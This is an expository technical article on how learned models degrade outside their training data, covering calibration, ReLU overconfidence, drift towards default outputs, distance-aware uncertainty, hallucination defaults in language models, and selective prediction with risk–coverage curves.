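# Graceful degradation of learned models outside their competence

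## What graceful degradation means for machines and for learned models

Machine learning has adopted the design goal of graceful degradation from engineering. A machine degrades gracefully when a problem reduces its performance but does not cause a sudden, unsignalled or harmful failure. For example, a building that loses mains power may keep operating with dimmed lights and slow lifts. A learned model is a program, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to example data. For such a model, the problem is usually an input that does not resemble the examples. The model may be very accurate on familiar inputs and badly wrong on unfamiliar ones, and its output may look the same in both cases.

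Engineers had a vocabulary for degradation before it became a machine-learning problem. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error in a system, and a failure as the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures even though faults are present. A building with a large enough generator is fault-tolerant because nobody inside notices a power cut. A system in a degraded mode still offers part of what its users need. A specification can list such modes in advance, such as slow service, limited service and emergency service.

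Fault tolerance works only while its assumptions hold. A storage system with three copies of every file can lose two disks without harm but loses data when a third fails. *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) points out that extra copies help less than one might hope, because failures tend to happen together. A software bug can affect every machine that runs the same program, and a manufacturing defect can ruin a whole batch of disks. If more failures occur than the design assumed, the system stops or operates incorrectly.

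Engineers call a system with this kind of cliff brittle. *Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, borrows its terms from materials science. Hardness is the level of performance while conditions stay within tolerance, ductility is the level of performance once they exceed it, and brittleness is hardness divided by ductility. The usefulness of a design is a weighted sum of hardness and ductility, with weights that depend on how often conditions are within or beyond tolerance.

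Suppose one design performs at 1.0 within tolerance and 0.1 outside it, while a more ductile design performs at 0.9 and 0.6. If the user values performance equally in both conditions, the brittle design has the higher average performance only when conditions stay within tolerance more than five sixths of the time. But it would always score higher on a test that never left the tolerance range. This is a concern for machine learning, where the standard test uses data from the same source as the training data.

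Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed that the designer write a second, weaker specification in advance for what a system should do once its assumptions have failed. Their method arranges specifications in a lattice, a partial ordering from stricter to looser, and pairs each one with a set of constraints on the program and its environment. While the strongest set holds, the program must meet its preferred specification. If the environment changes so that only a weaker set holds, the program may also do things that are "undesired but tolerated".

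In one of their examples, a program should preferably hand out the oldest item in a queue. When another process has locked that item, the program may hand out the oldest unlocked item instead. The order is then slightly wrong, but in a way the designer has considered and accepted. Other examples deal with crashed machines, broken network links and a program that reads a value too soon after another program has written it.

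Zhou and colleagues ask that degraded behaviour still mean something to the user, because otherwise any system that keeps running could be said to degrade gracefully. Their example is a store of source code that has lost the March version of one file. Under their strictest rule, the system presents the whole collection as it stood in February, which is out of date but still lets a programmer build working software. Under a looser rule, the system keeps newer versions of unrelated files, and so loses less, at the risk of showing a combination that never existed and may not work. Zhou and colleagues measure the loss by counting the commands that the degraded state does not reflect. That count is usually larger when the guarantee about what remains is stronger.

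### When no part has broken

Both proposals need a trigger. When a disk stops responding, for example, the system detects the loss and a predefined rule selects the weaker specification. But when a learned model receives an unfamiliar input, no part has broken. The model runs the same arithmetic on the same parameters and produces an output in the usual format.

Car safety standards already reflect this difference. The ISO 26262 series, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) instead covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in a system's specification or performance. A car may misperceive its surroundings even when every component works as built, and ISO notes that such causes matter particularly for functions that use machine learning.

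*Topological Uncertainty* (2021) tests a network on an image of a handwritten zero from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, while corrupting more and more of the image's pixels. The network's confidence stays very close to 1 throughout, so someone monitoring only confidence would have no reason to suspect that the input had changed.

A better detector would supply the missing trigger but not the weaker specification. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) separates the question of when to trust a model from the question of what to predict when the model isn't trusted. A score for how unusual an input is helps only with the first question. The user therefore chooses a fallback prediction in advance, in the form of a probability distribution over answers. The method blends the model's prediction with this fallback, and the model's share shrinks towards zero as the input gets further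 from the training data. This is quite similar to Herlihy and Wing's approach, except that the change is gradual rather than abrupt. The method controls the transition, but the quality of the fallback depends on the user's choice.

There is also no agreed point at which the switch should happen. Researchers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, but Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no generally accepted precise definition and varies in meaning with the application. A designer can specify exactly what it means for two disks out of three to have failed, but will find it much harder to write a test that a program can use to check whether a scene still resembles the training images.

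### Three properties under one name

*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) defines graceful degradation in machine learning as limiting the drop in a model's performance as it processes data further from its training distribution. Dymond divides the methods into passive and active ones. In a passive approach, the model handles unfamiliar input using only what it already has. In an active approach, it takes in further information, and engineers update or retrain it.

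Dymond's example is a drone that surveys the damage after a natural disaster. A passive system might report that it is uncertain and recommend that a person catalogue the area. It might also give a coarser answer, identifying land as flooded without naming the type of land underneath. An active system might ask an operator to label the images it is uncertain about and then learn from the labels, or be fully retrained if the new region differs too much from the old one. Active methods can extend a model's competence, but they need time and labels, so they do little for the drone on its first pass over an unfamiliar coast.

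The definition is narrower than the worry behind it. Dymond writes that the trouble with errors on out-of-distribution inputs is the manner in which they occur, above all the misplaced confidence, whereas the definition concerns the size of the drop. It is clearer to treat graceful degradation as three separate properties:

- The decline is gradual: slightly stranger inputs cost slightly more performance.
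- The decline is signalled: some output of the system, such as a confidence score, changes as performance falls. A confidence score is a number computed for each input that is meant to be higher when the model is more likely to be right.
- The resulting behaviour is tolerable: people who depend on the system can live with what it does in its weakened state.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A classifier of medical scans might slip from 95% to 70% accuracy as the scanner ages, while its stated confidence stays at 97%. The decline is gradual, but nothing signals it, and the results may well be intolerable. A driverless car that pulls over safely when heavy snow begins goes from full service to none within a minute, but it signals the change with its hazard lights. A drone can raise an alarm about an unfamiliar scene and still crash because nobody built a response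 to the alarm. A sales forecasting model that returns the long-run average for an unfamiliar product gives no warning, yet may do no great harm.

Whether behaviour is tolerable depends on more than the model. Sinha and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on separate test inputs from the competence of the whole robot, which acts on the model's outputs repeatedly in a changing environment. A delivery drone that fails to detect a pedestrian could cause a disaster, and they argue for safeguards that keep such an error from becoming a system failure. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly ranks success above a safe fallback and a safe fallback above an error. The fallback might be saying "I don't know", restoring a database to an earlier state, or handing over to another model.

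### Terms for shift, confidence and error

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and its severity is the size of that difference. More exactly, the two sets of data follow different joint probability distributions over inputs and correct answers. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, while the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Pedestrians look different in the dark, but the correct label for them is still "pedestrian". A different kind of shift occurs when a drone's motors slowly wear out. The same command then produces a different movement, so the relation between input and answer has changed, and even a model that had learned the old relation perfectly would be wrong.

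A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model had too little relevant training data (epistemic uncertainty). More data of the right kind would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. If two experts disagree about a smudged digit, for example, more smudged digits would not settle it. Dymond treats epistemic uncertainty as the more important kind for graceful degradation. It can arise even when the overall distribution has not changed, because the training data may include little that is relevant to a rare input.

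Classifiers commonly compute their confidence with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each raw output and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities. They can be treated as probabilities only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

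The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which Dymond traces to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. One sorts the predictions into intervals by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each interval, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in interval b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 540 of them right, then makes 400 at 80% confidence and gets 240 right. In the first interval, accuracy equals confidence, so the gap is zero. In the second, accuracy is 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08. This error depends on the data as well as the model, so a low value on familiar inputs does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Sinha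 and colleagues say that keeping confidence calibrated under a shift is generally hard.

Describing a model that may abstain (give no answer or say "I don't know") takes two figures. The answer rate, called coverage in the literature, is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers 600 cases out of 1,000 and gets 30 of those wrong has an answer rate of 60% and a risk of 5%. Some researchers, including Arora and colleagues, define the error rate as the share of all cases that the model gets wrong, which would be 3% here. Neither risk nor this error rate means much without the answer rate, since a model can avoid every error by never answering.

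### What a good signal is worth

In a simple scoring scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is a, answering earns an average of a − 4(1 − a) = 5a − 4 points, which is positive only when a is above 80%. If a wrong answer loses k points, the break-even accuracy is k / (k + 1), so a system that loses 99 points for each mistake should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

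In this example, accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and then to 40% as conditions worsen. One system always answers, while another has an accurate estimate of its own accuracy in each condition and answers only when that estimate is above the break-even point.

| Accuracy | Points per case, always answering | Points per case, answering only above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 0 |
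| 40% | −2.0 | 0 |

The two models are equally accurate in every row, so the whole difference comes from the signal and the freedom to act on it. Arora and colleagues use an equivalent reward on a different scale, with 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value in between for a fallback. Setting that value at 0.8 gives the same break-even point, because adding 4 to each score in the example and dividing by 5 converts it to their scale.

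A useful confidence score must be calibrated on average and must also separate the cases where the model is reliable from those where it is not. This separation is the central difficulty for methods of abstention, and calibration alone would not produce the results in the right-hand column. Suppose the three conditions are equally common, so that overall accuracy is about 68%. A model that reports 68% confidence on every input then has an expected calibration error of zero across the mixture. But it never passes the 80% threshold, so it always abstains and scores zero, whereas the system in the right-hand column averages 0.25 points per case.

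A calibration error lowers a model's score only when it puts the confidence estimate on the wrong side of the threshold for answering. A model that reports 70% confidence when its accuracy is 40% is off by 30 percentage points, but it loses nothing because it would abstain at either figure. One that reports 85% when its accuracy is 70% is off by only 15, but it answers when it should abstain and loses half a point per case on average.

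The example's most generous assumption is probably that abstaining scores zero. If an unanswered case loses 1 point, the break-even accuracy drops to 60%, and at 70% accuracy answering is the better choice, even though it loses half a point on average. A drone in flight may have no low-penalty way to abstain, since it must send some command to its motors at every moment. A simpler, trusted controller that can take over and land the drone would reduce that penalty.

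## What a network outputs when an input is unlike its training data

A learned model with no alarm or backup controller still produces an output for every input, so its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on what the network itself computes. Two findings about this behaviour seem to conflict. One is a proof that a common type of classifier becomes almost certain of its answer when an input is far enough from the training data. The other comes from experiments in which predictions on unfamiliar inputs drifted towards a constant, cautious answer.

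### Confidence that grows without limit

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input far enough brings the confidence of a classifier built from ReLUs arbitrarily close to 100% for one class.

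Their argument starts from the fact that each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, each raw output of the network is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns therefore divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, with one such function in each. The regions are convex, so a straight line that has left a region never enters it again. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a ray. The ray can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one of them for good. From there on, the raw output for class k is

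f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k

where s_k and a_k are fixed numbers. The class with the largest slope s_k gains a lead over every other class that grows in proportion to α, and the softmax function turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1. With two classes, slopes of 2 and 1 and no constants, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, a very weak condition. Dividing all the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, a common way to calibrate a classifier, slows the rise in confidence but leaves the limit at 100%. Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold does not help either, because confidence on these inputs eventually exceeds any threshold below 100%.

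The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be scaled up forever. To measure how much scaling is needed in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the digits of MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, more than 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

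Results on real photographs were less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 74% on photographs of classrooms. The last two figures are still far too high, since neither house numbers nor classrooms belong to any of the network's ten classes.

Hein and colleagues also tried to remove this overconfidence through training. They added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the version that produced the highest confidence, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on that version. Average confidence on house numbers dropped from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, it stayed at 76%. The scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose to 45, so the network still became extremely confident, but only when inputs were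 scaled up more.

### Drift towards a default output

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, usually behave quite differently. As inputs become less like the training data, they argued, predictions move towards the default output. This is the best constant prediction a model could make without seeing the input, and the literature calls it the optimal constant solution. In symbols, it is the value f that minimises the average training loss (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i), where y_i is the correct answer for example i and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. It depends on the loss function:

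| Loss function | What the model predicts | Default output |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | The share of each class in the training data |
| Mean squared error | A number | The average of the training answers |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean and a spread | The mean and spread of the training answers |

A classifier trained on ten equally common classes defaults to a probability of 10% for each, which anyone monitoring confidence would notice. A network trained with mean squared error defaults to the average of its training targets, which gives no sign that anything is wrong.

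Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions:

- CIFAR-10, with added noise and other corruptions
- ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects
- OfficeHome, with training on product pictures and tests on clip art, paintings and ordinary photographs
- two sets from a benchmark called BREEDS, with new subtypes of familiar classes
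- skin lesions, with patients from different countries
- faces labelled by age, with blurring
- Amazon reviews, with different reviewers

They scored the size of a shift by training a simple classifier to tell the training data from the test data. The score is the classifier's average predicted probability that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

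For models that output probabilities, they measured the distance from the default output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the prediction and q the default. With ten equally common classes, the distance is 2.3 for a fully certain prediction, about 0.5 for one that gives 50% to one class and splits the rest evenly, and zero for the default. For models trained with mean squared error, they used the squared difference.

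The distance shrank as the shift score rose, across all three loss functions, for both text and images, and in both convolutional networks and transformers. The models that predict a spread also predicted a larger one as the shift grew. Raw outputs getting smaller on unfamiliar inputs can't explain that increase, though it would make a classifier look less certain.

The shift score is high whenever two datasets are easy to tell apart, even if the test set is an unusual slice of the training data that the model handles well. The distance measure can be compared between datasets only if they have about the same mix of correct answers. In the Amazon test, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that had been misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection probably caused some of the drift by itself.

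### Why unfamiliar features shrink

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues found that the weights respond mainly to a few directions, and that the features of training inputs lie largely along them. Features of unfamiliar inputs point elsewhere. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two features and ignores the second. A familiar input with features (3, 0.5) produces 6, while an unfamiliar one with features (0.5, 3) produces only 1, although the two feature vectors have the same length. The signal from an unfamiliar input weakens further at each layer, until the biases largely determine the output.

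That alone would explain why the output approaches a constant, but not why the constant is the default output. To test this, the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero and computed the output from the biases alone. This output closely matched the default. They saw the same pattern with rotated digits, noisy CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet sketches, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the features.

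Kang and colleagues prove their theorems for a much simpler case, a ReLU network without biases that sorts inputs into two classes. The inputs have a length of at most 1, the network fits every training example, and training takes infinitely small steps. If such a network is deep and wide enough, each trained weight matrix responds to nearly a single direction, and an input whose features have almost no component along that direction at any layer produces a very small output. Kang and colleagues infer from their experiments, not from the theorems, that unfamiliar inputs have such features. They also show that if the network has one bias, added at the end, that bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore matches the default output only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

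Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. They altered MNIST digits adversarially, using small pixel changes computed to make the classifier fail. Its predictions moved away from the default, and the features grew instead of shrinking, probably because the changes push the features towards the directions that the weights respond to. In the age model, blurring a face moved predictions towards the default, but scattering random bright and dark pixels over it moved them away. The model predicted higher ages for speckled faces, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Predictions therefore do not drift towards the default when an unfamiliar input contains something the network responds to strongly, whether by chance or because an attacker put it there.

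### How both findings can be true

The two results concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction and increase its length without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change what an image contains while its pixels stay within their normal range, and their theorems cap the input's length. One network can show both effects. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the raw output by the same number. Suppose an image in an unfamiliar direction produces a raw output one tenth the size of a familiar image's. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's pixels by 100 keeps its direction but makes its output ten times the size of the familiar image's.

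The number of input dimensions also matters. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that some training sets lead infinitely wide ReLU networks to produce outputs of unlimited size. The proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions. That condition rarely holds in very high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that this partly explains what Kang and colleagues saw.

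Ziomek and colleagues also proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps the output bounded for every input and every training set. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so the overall scale of a very large input mostly cancels. In their experiments with small networks trained on simple curves, those without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, while those with it levelled off.

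In a more realistic test, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, normalised networks explained 50% of the variation in a structural measurement, compared with 31% for a plain network, although the two were nearly equal on small proteins. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that if the true relation keeps rising beyond the training data, a bounded output will be wrong because it levels off.

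Other recent work limits how far either finding generalises. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) reports that networks using the S-shaped tanh or sigmoid functions instead of ReLUs approach a constant near the border of the training data, and that the value of this constant depends heavily on that data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts Kang and colleagues' result as a counterexample to the view that networks diverge, and restricts that view to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. Neither outcome is inevitable, as *Into the danger zone* (2026) points to a growing body of work in scientific computing in which networks stay accurate well outside their training range. It also derives how far that accuracy can extend when the function to be learned is smooth enough.

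*Exactness at Inference* also argues that convergence can be more dangerous, because a plausible mid-range number arouses less suspicion than an extreme one. This seems right for a model that outputs a single number. An operator would question a pressure estimate of a million atmospheres, but not one equal to the average in the training data. The argument is weaker for a classifier, where the default output usually appears as low confidence.

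### Choosing a loss with a cautious default

If predictions drift towards a known default, a designer can try to make that default lead to a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their model predicts the score of each action, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted score. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the image would predict 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points for each class. Abstaining always scores 0, so the system should abstain when its predictions are close to these defaults.

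As the researchers added noise to photographs of automobiles, the predicted scores moved roughly towards these values and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same task never abstained. Abstaining is not the correct label for any training image, so its default probability is zero. Drifting towards the default therefore only makes the classifier less certain which class to guess.

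On OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, all the approaches also scored about equally on familiar images, and the reward predictor's advantage over the classifier grew as the shift increased. Kang and colleagues also compared both with an ideal classifier, which they calibrated on the shifted data itself and gave the best possible threshold for abstaining. The reward predictor came much closer to this ideal than the ordinary classifier did.

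The comparison is somewhat generous, because a practical system would normally let the classifier abstain below a confidence threshold. Kang and colleagues say that their method probably does not beat the best existing ones. The experiment does show that two models with similar accuracy on familiar data can behave very differently on unfamiliar data only because their loss functions differ.

The method also depends on the mix of classes. If a class makes up a share p of the training data, its default score is 5p − 4. This is negative for every class in a balanced dataset, but if 90% of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy, the default score for "healthy" is 0.5, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining. The system would then tend to call any strange scan healthy. A designer could rebalance the data or increase the penalty for errors, but would have to check the default before relying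 on it.

### Models that track distance from the data

A Gaussian process returns to a default by construction. This statistical model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and updates it with the training data. A kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the common radial basis function kernel, the correlation is exp(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the only training example has a noise-free value y, the prediction at distance d is y × exp(−d²/2) and its variance is 1 − exp(−d²). At a distance of 1, the prediction is 61% of y and the variance is 0.63. At a distance of 3, the prediction is about 1% of y and the variance is almost exactly 1, so the model has effectively returned to its prior.

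This decline is gradual and signalled, and the designer directly chooses where it ends. It depends on a kernel that measures distance in a way that suits the problem, and intervals from Gaussian processes also fail on some real shifts. Doubling the number of training examples requires about eight times as much computation.

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) tried to make neural networks distance-aware, meaning that some measure of a network's uncertainty rises steadily with an input's distance from the training data. Ordinary classifiers lack this property because their confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundaries between classes. They can therefore be confident about an input that is far from all the training data, as long as it is also far from any boundary.

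Their justification is that if the correct answers outside the training domain could be anything, the prediction with the smallest worst-case penalty gives every class the same probability. The best overall strategy therefore mixes the learned prediction with this uniform one, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar. Estimating that probability requires some measure of distance from the training data. The uniform prediction matches the default output when the classes are balanced, but for a dataset that is 90% healthy scans, the default gives "healthy" a probability of 90%, while the uniform prediction gives it 50%.

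Liu and colleagues replace an ordinary network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limit the weights of the earlier layers with spectral normalisation. The limit is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps an unfamiliar input to almost the same features as a familiar one. When that happens, no output layer can distinguish the two, so the network's confidence stays high on the unfamiliar input instead of falling.

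The protection applies to networks made of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1, then the block multiplies that distance by between 1 − α and 1 + α. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the final distance could be from about 0.001 to 58 times the original.

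In practice the method works better than this bound suggests. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the method matches a deep ensemble (several separately trained networks whose predictions are combined) in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, while using close to the same amount of computation as running one network.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, reached a less favourable conclusion about single-network methods as a group. They tested the methods under gradually increasing shift, in image classification and in street scenes where the model labels every pixel. The methods detected unfamiliar inputs well, but many had poorly calibrated uncertainty under shift. They point out that the original tests of Liu and colleagues' method had measured calibration only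 on familiar data. Distance from the training data is not a measure of error, because a model may handle a distant input correctly and fail on a close one.

Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, measured distance awareness by sampling points and counting how often a model's uncertainty rose in the direction leading away from the nearest reference point in the training data. It rose at 99.6% to 100% of points for Gaussian processes but at only about 50% for ensembles, no better than chance.

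Fitting curves to each input coordinate separately can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. If the reference points are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), then (−1, 2) also looks familiar, because each of its coordinates appears in a reference point. With m reference points in n dimensions, there are m^n such combinations, and only m of them are actual reference points. In two dimensions, a correction that adds uncertainty with distance from the actual points raised the score from 84–87% to over 99% on a test that checks only whether uncertainty rises with distance, not whether it rises by the right amount.

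### What a language model falls back on

Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining on a vast body of text supplies most of the knowledge, and fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples shapes how the model responds. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that the model's default comes from the fine-tuning examples that require facts it didn't learn in pretraining. The model can't easily learn to derive those answers from the questions, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually receive. Under their hypothesis, it gives this "blind guess" whenever it later meets an unfamiliar question.

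Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta. They rated a question's unfamiliarity by how poorly the model answered it before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model on multiple-choice questions. In both training sets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model approached equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second approached half B and half C.

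One experiment compared models trained on three sets of labels for trivia questions. The model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but neither the labels nor its replies depended on how familiar the questions were. The effect of the "I don't know" labels therefore depends on which examples have them, not just on how many do.

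The same logic applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. If a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong answer or an abstention loses 3, guessing among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining. The model fine-tuned with these scores guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it abstained. As with CIFAR-10, the model fell back on a default, but here the default was determined by the unfamiliar examples rather than by the training set as a whole.

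Reinforcement learning often uses a second model, called a reward model, to score the language model's answers. The reward model also gives a default score to unfamiliar inputs. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly had high scores, it will score unfamiliar claims highly, which trains the language model to invent facts. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on answers written by the same base model. Such answers are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores there. In generated biographies, 64% of facts were true with this reward model, compared with 53% with a standard one and 47% without reinforcement learning. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

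These experiments used one small model, fine-tuned for one narrow task at a time. The explanation also covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, but many real questions are partly familiar. For example, a model may have learned who directed a film but not how it ends. Kang and colleagues do not establish what a model will output in such cases.

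## Declining to answer when confidence is low

Selective prediction is the simplest way to act on a drop in confidence. The model computes an answer and a confidence score for each input, and the system gives the answer if the score meets a threshold and abstains otherwise. The model can stay unchanged. The designer chooses the score, which determines which inputs the system declines first, and the threshold, which determines how many it declines.

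### Setting a threshold from costs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for trading errors against abstentions. The rule assumes that the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, naming that class costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p < c, so the system should answer when

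p > 1 − c

If an error loses e and an abstention loses r, both relative to a correct answer, a model should answer when its probability of being right is above 1 − r/e. Suppose a scoring scheme awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts k for an error and gives nothing for an abstention. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention then loses 1 point and an error loses k + 1, so the threshold equals the break-even accuracy of k/(k + 1). With two classes, the top probability is never below 50%, so a model should always answer if an abstention loses more than half as much as an error.

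*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost of declining, c(x), that can vary with the input x. This would suit a hospital where a second opinion costs more at night than during the day.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to estimate p. With c = 0.2, it only has to determine whether p is above 0.8. A two-class model trained with false alarms weighted four times as heavily as misses will learn to predict "positive" only above that level. A second model can do the same for "negative", and the system abstains when neither model gives an answer.

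Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the abstention rate. Suppose lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89 makes the system answer another 2% of cases. Each of these answers has a 10–11% chance of being wrong, so together they add errors on about 0.2% of all cases. Adding up the errors from each such step gives the total error rate without labelled examples, but only if the probabilities are right. If they aren't, a single threshold may not be the best choice either. For example, a model that is overconfident about one class needs a higher threshold for that class.

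Often nobody can say how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes two approaches that don't require this comparison. The designer can set a maximum risk and have the model answer as many cases as that allows, or set a minimum answer rate and make the risk as low as possible. A clinic whose specialists have time to read a fifth of all scans would set the minimum answer rate at 80%.

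### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a model makes ten predictions and gets seven right. The table ranks them by confidence and shows the result of lowering the threshold to answer one more case at a time.

| Confidence | Correct? | Answer rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | no | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 50% | 20% |
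| 0.86 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 0.71 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 0.62 | yes | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | no | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answers seven cases with a risk of 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.92 increases the risk to 25%, because the system declines three cases it would have answered correctly but still gives a confident wrong answer to the fourth-ranked case.

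The area under the curve summarises the ranking in one number. For a finite list, it is the average of the risk column, here 0.153. A perfect ranking of the same predictions would put the three errors last and score 0.065, while a random ranking would score 0.30 on average. Rescaling the area so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random gives (0.153 − 0.065) / (0.30 − 0.065), or about 0.38.

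The area under the risk-coverage curve depends heavily on the most confident predictions. With ten predictions, an error on the most confident one counts towards all ten risks and adds 0.29 to the area, while an error on the least confident one adds only 0.01. The area also averages the risk over answer rates that nobody would choose, so a clinic that needs to answer 80% of cases should look at the risk at that rate.

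Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model's accuracy at each answer rate with that of the perfect ranking. If overall accuracy is a, the best possible accuracy is 100% up to an answer rate of a, and a/c at any higher answer rate c. In the example, overall accuracy is 70%, so the best possible accuracy at an answer rate of 80% is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. The model reaches 75%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

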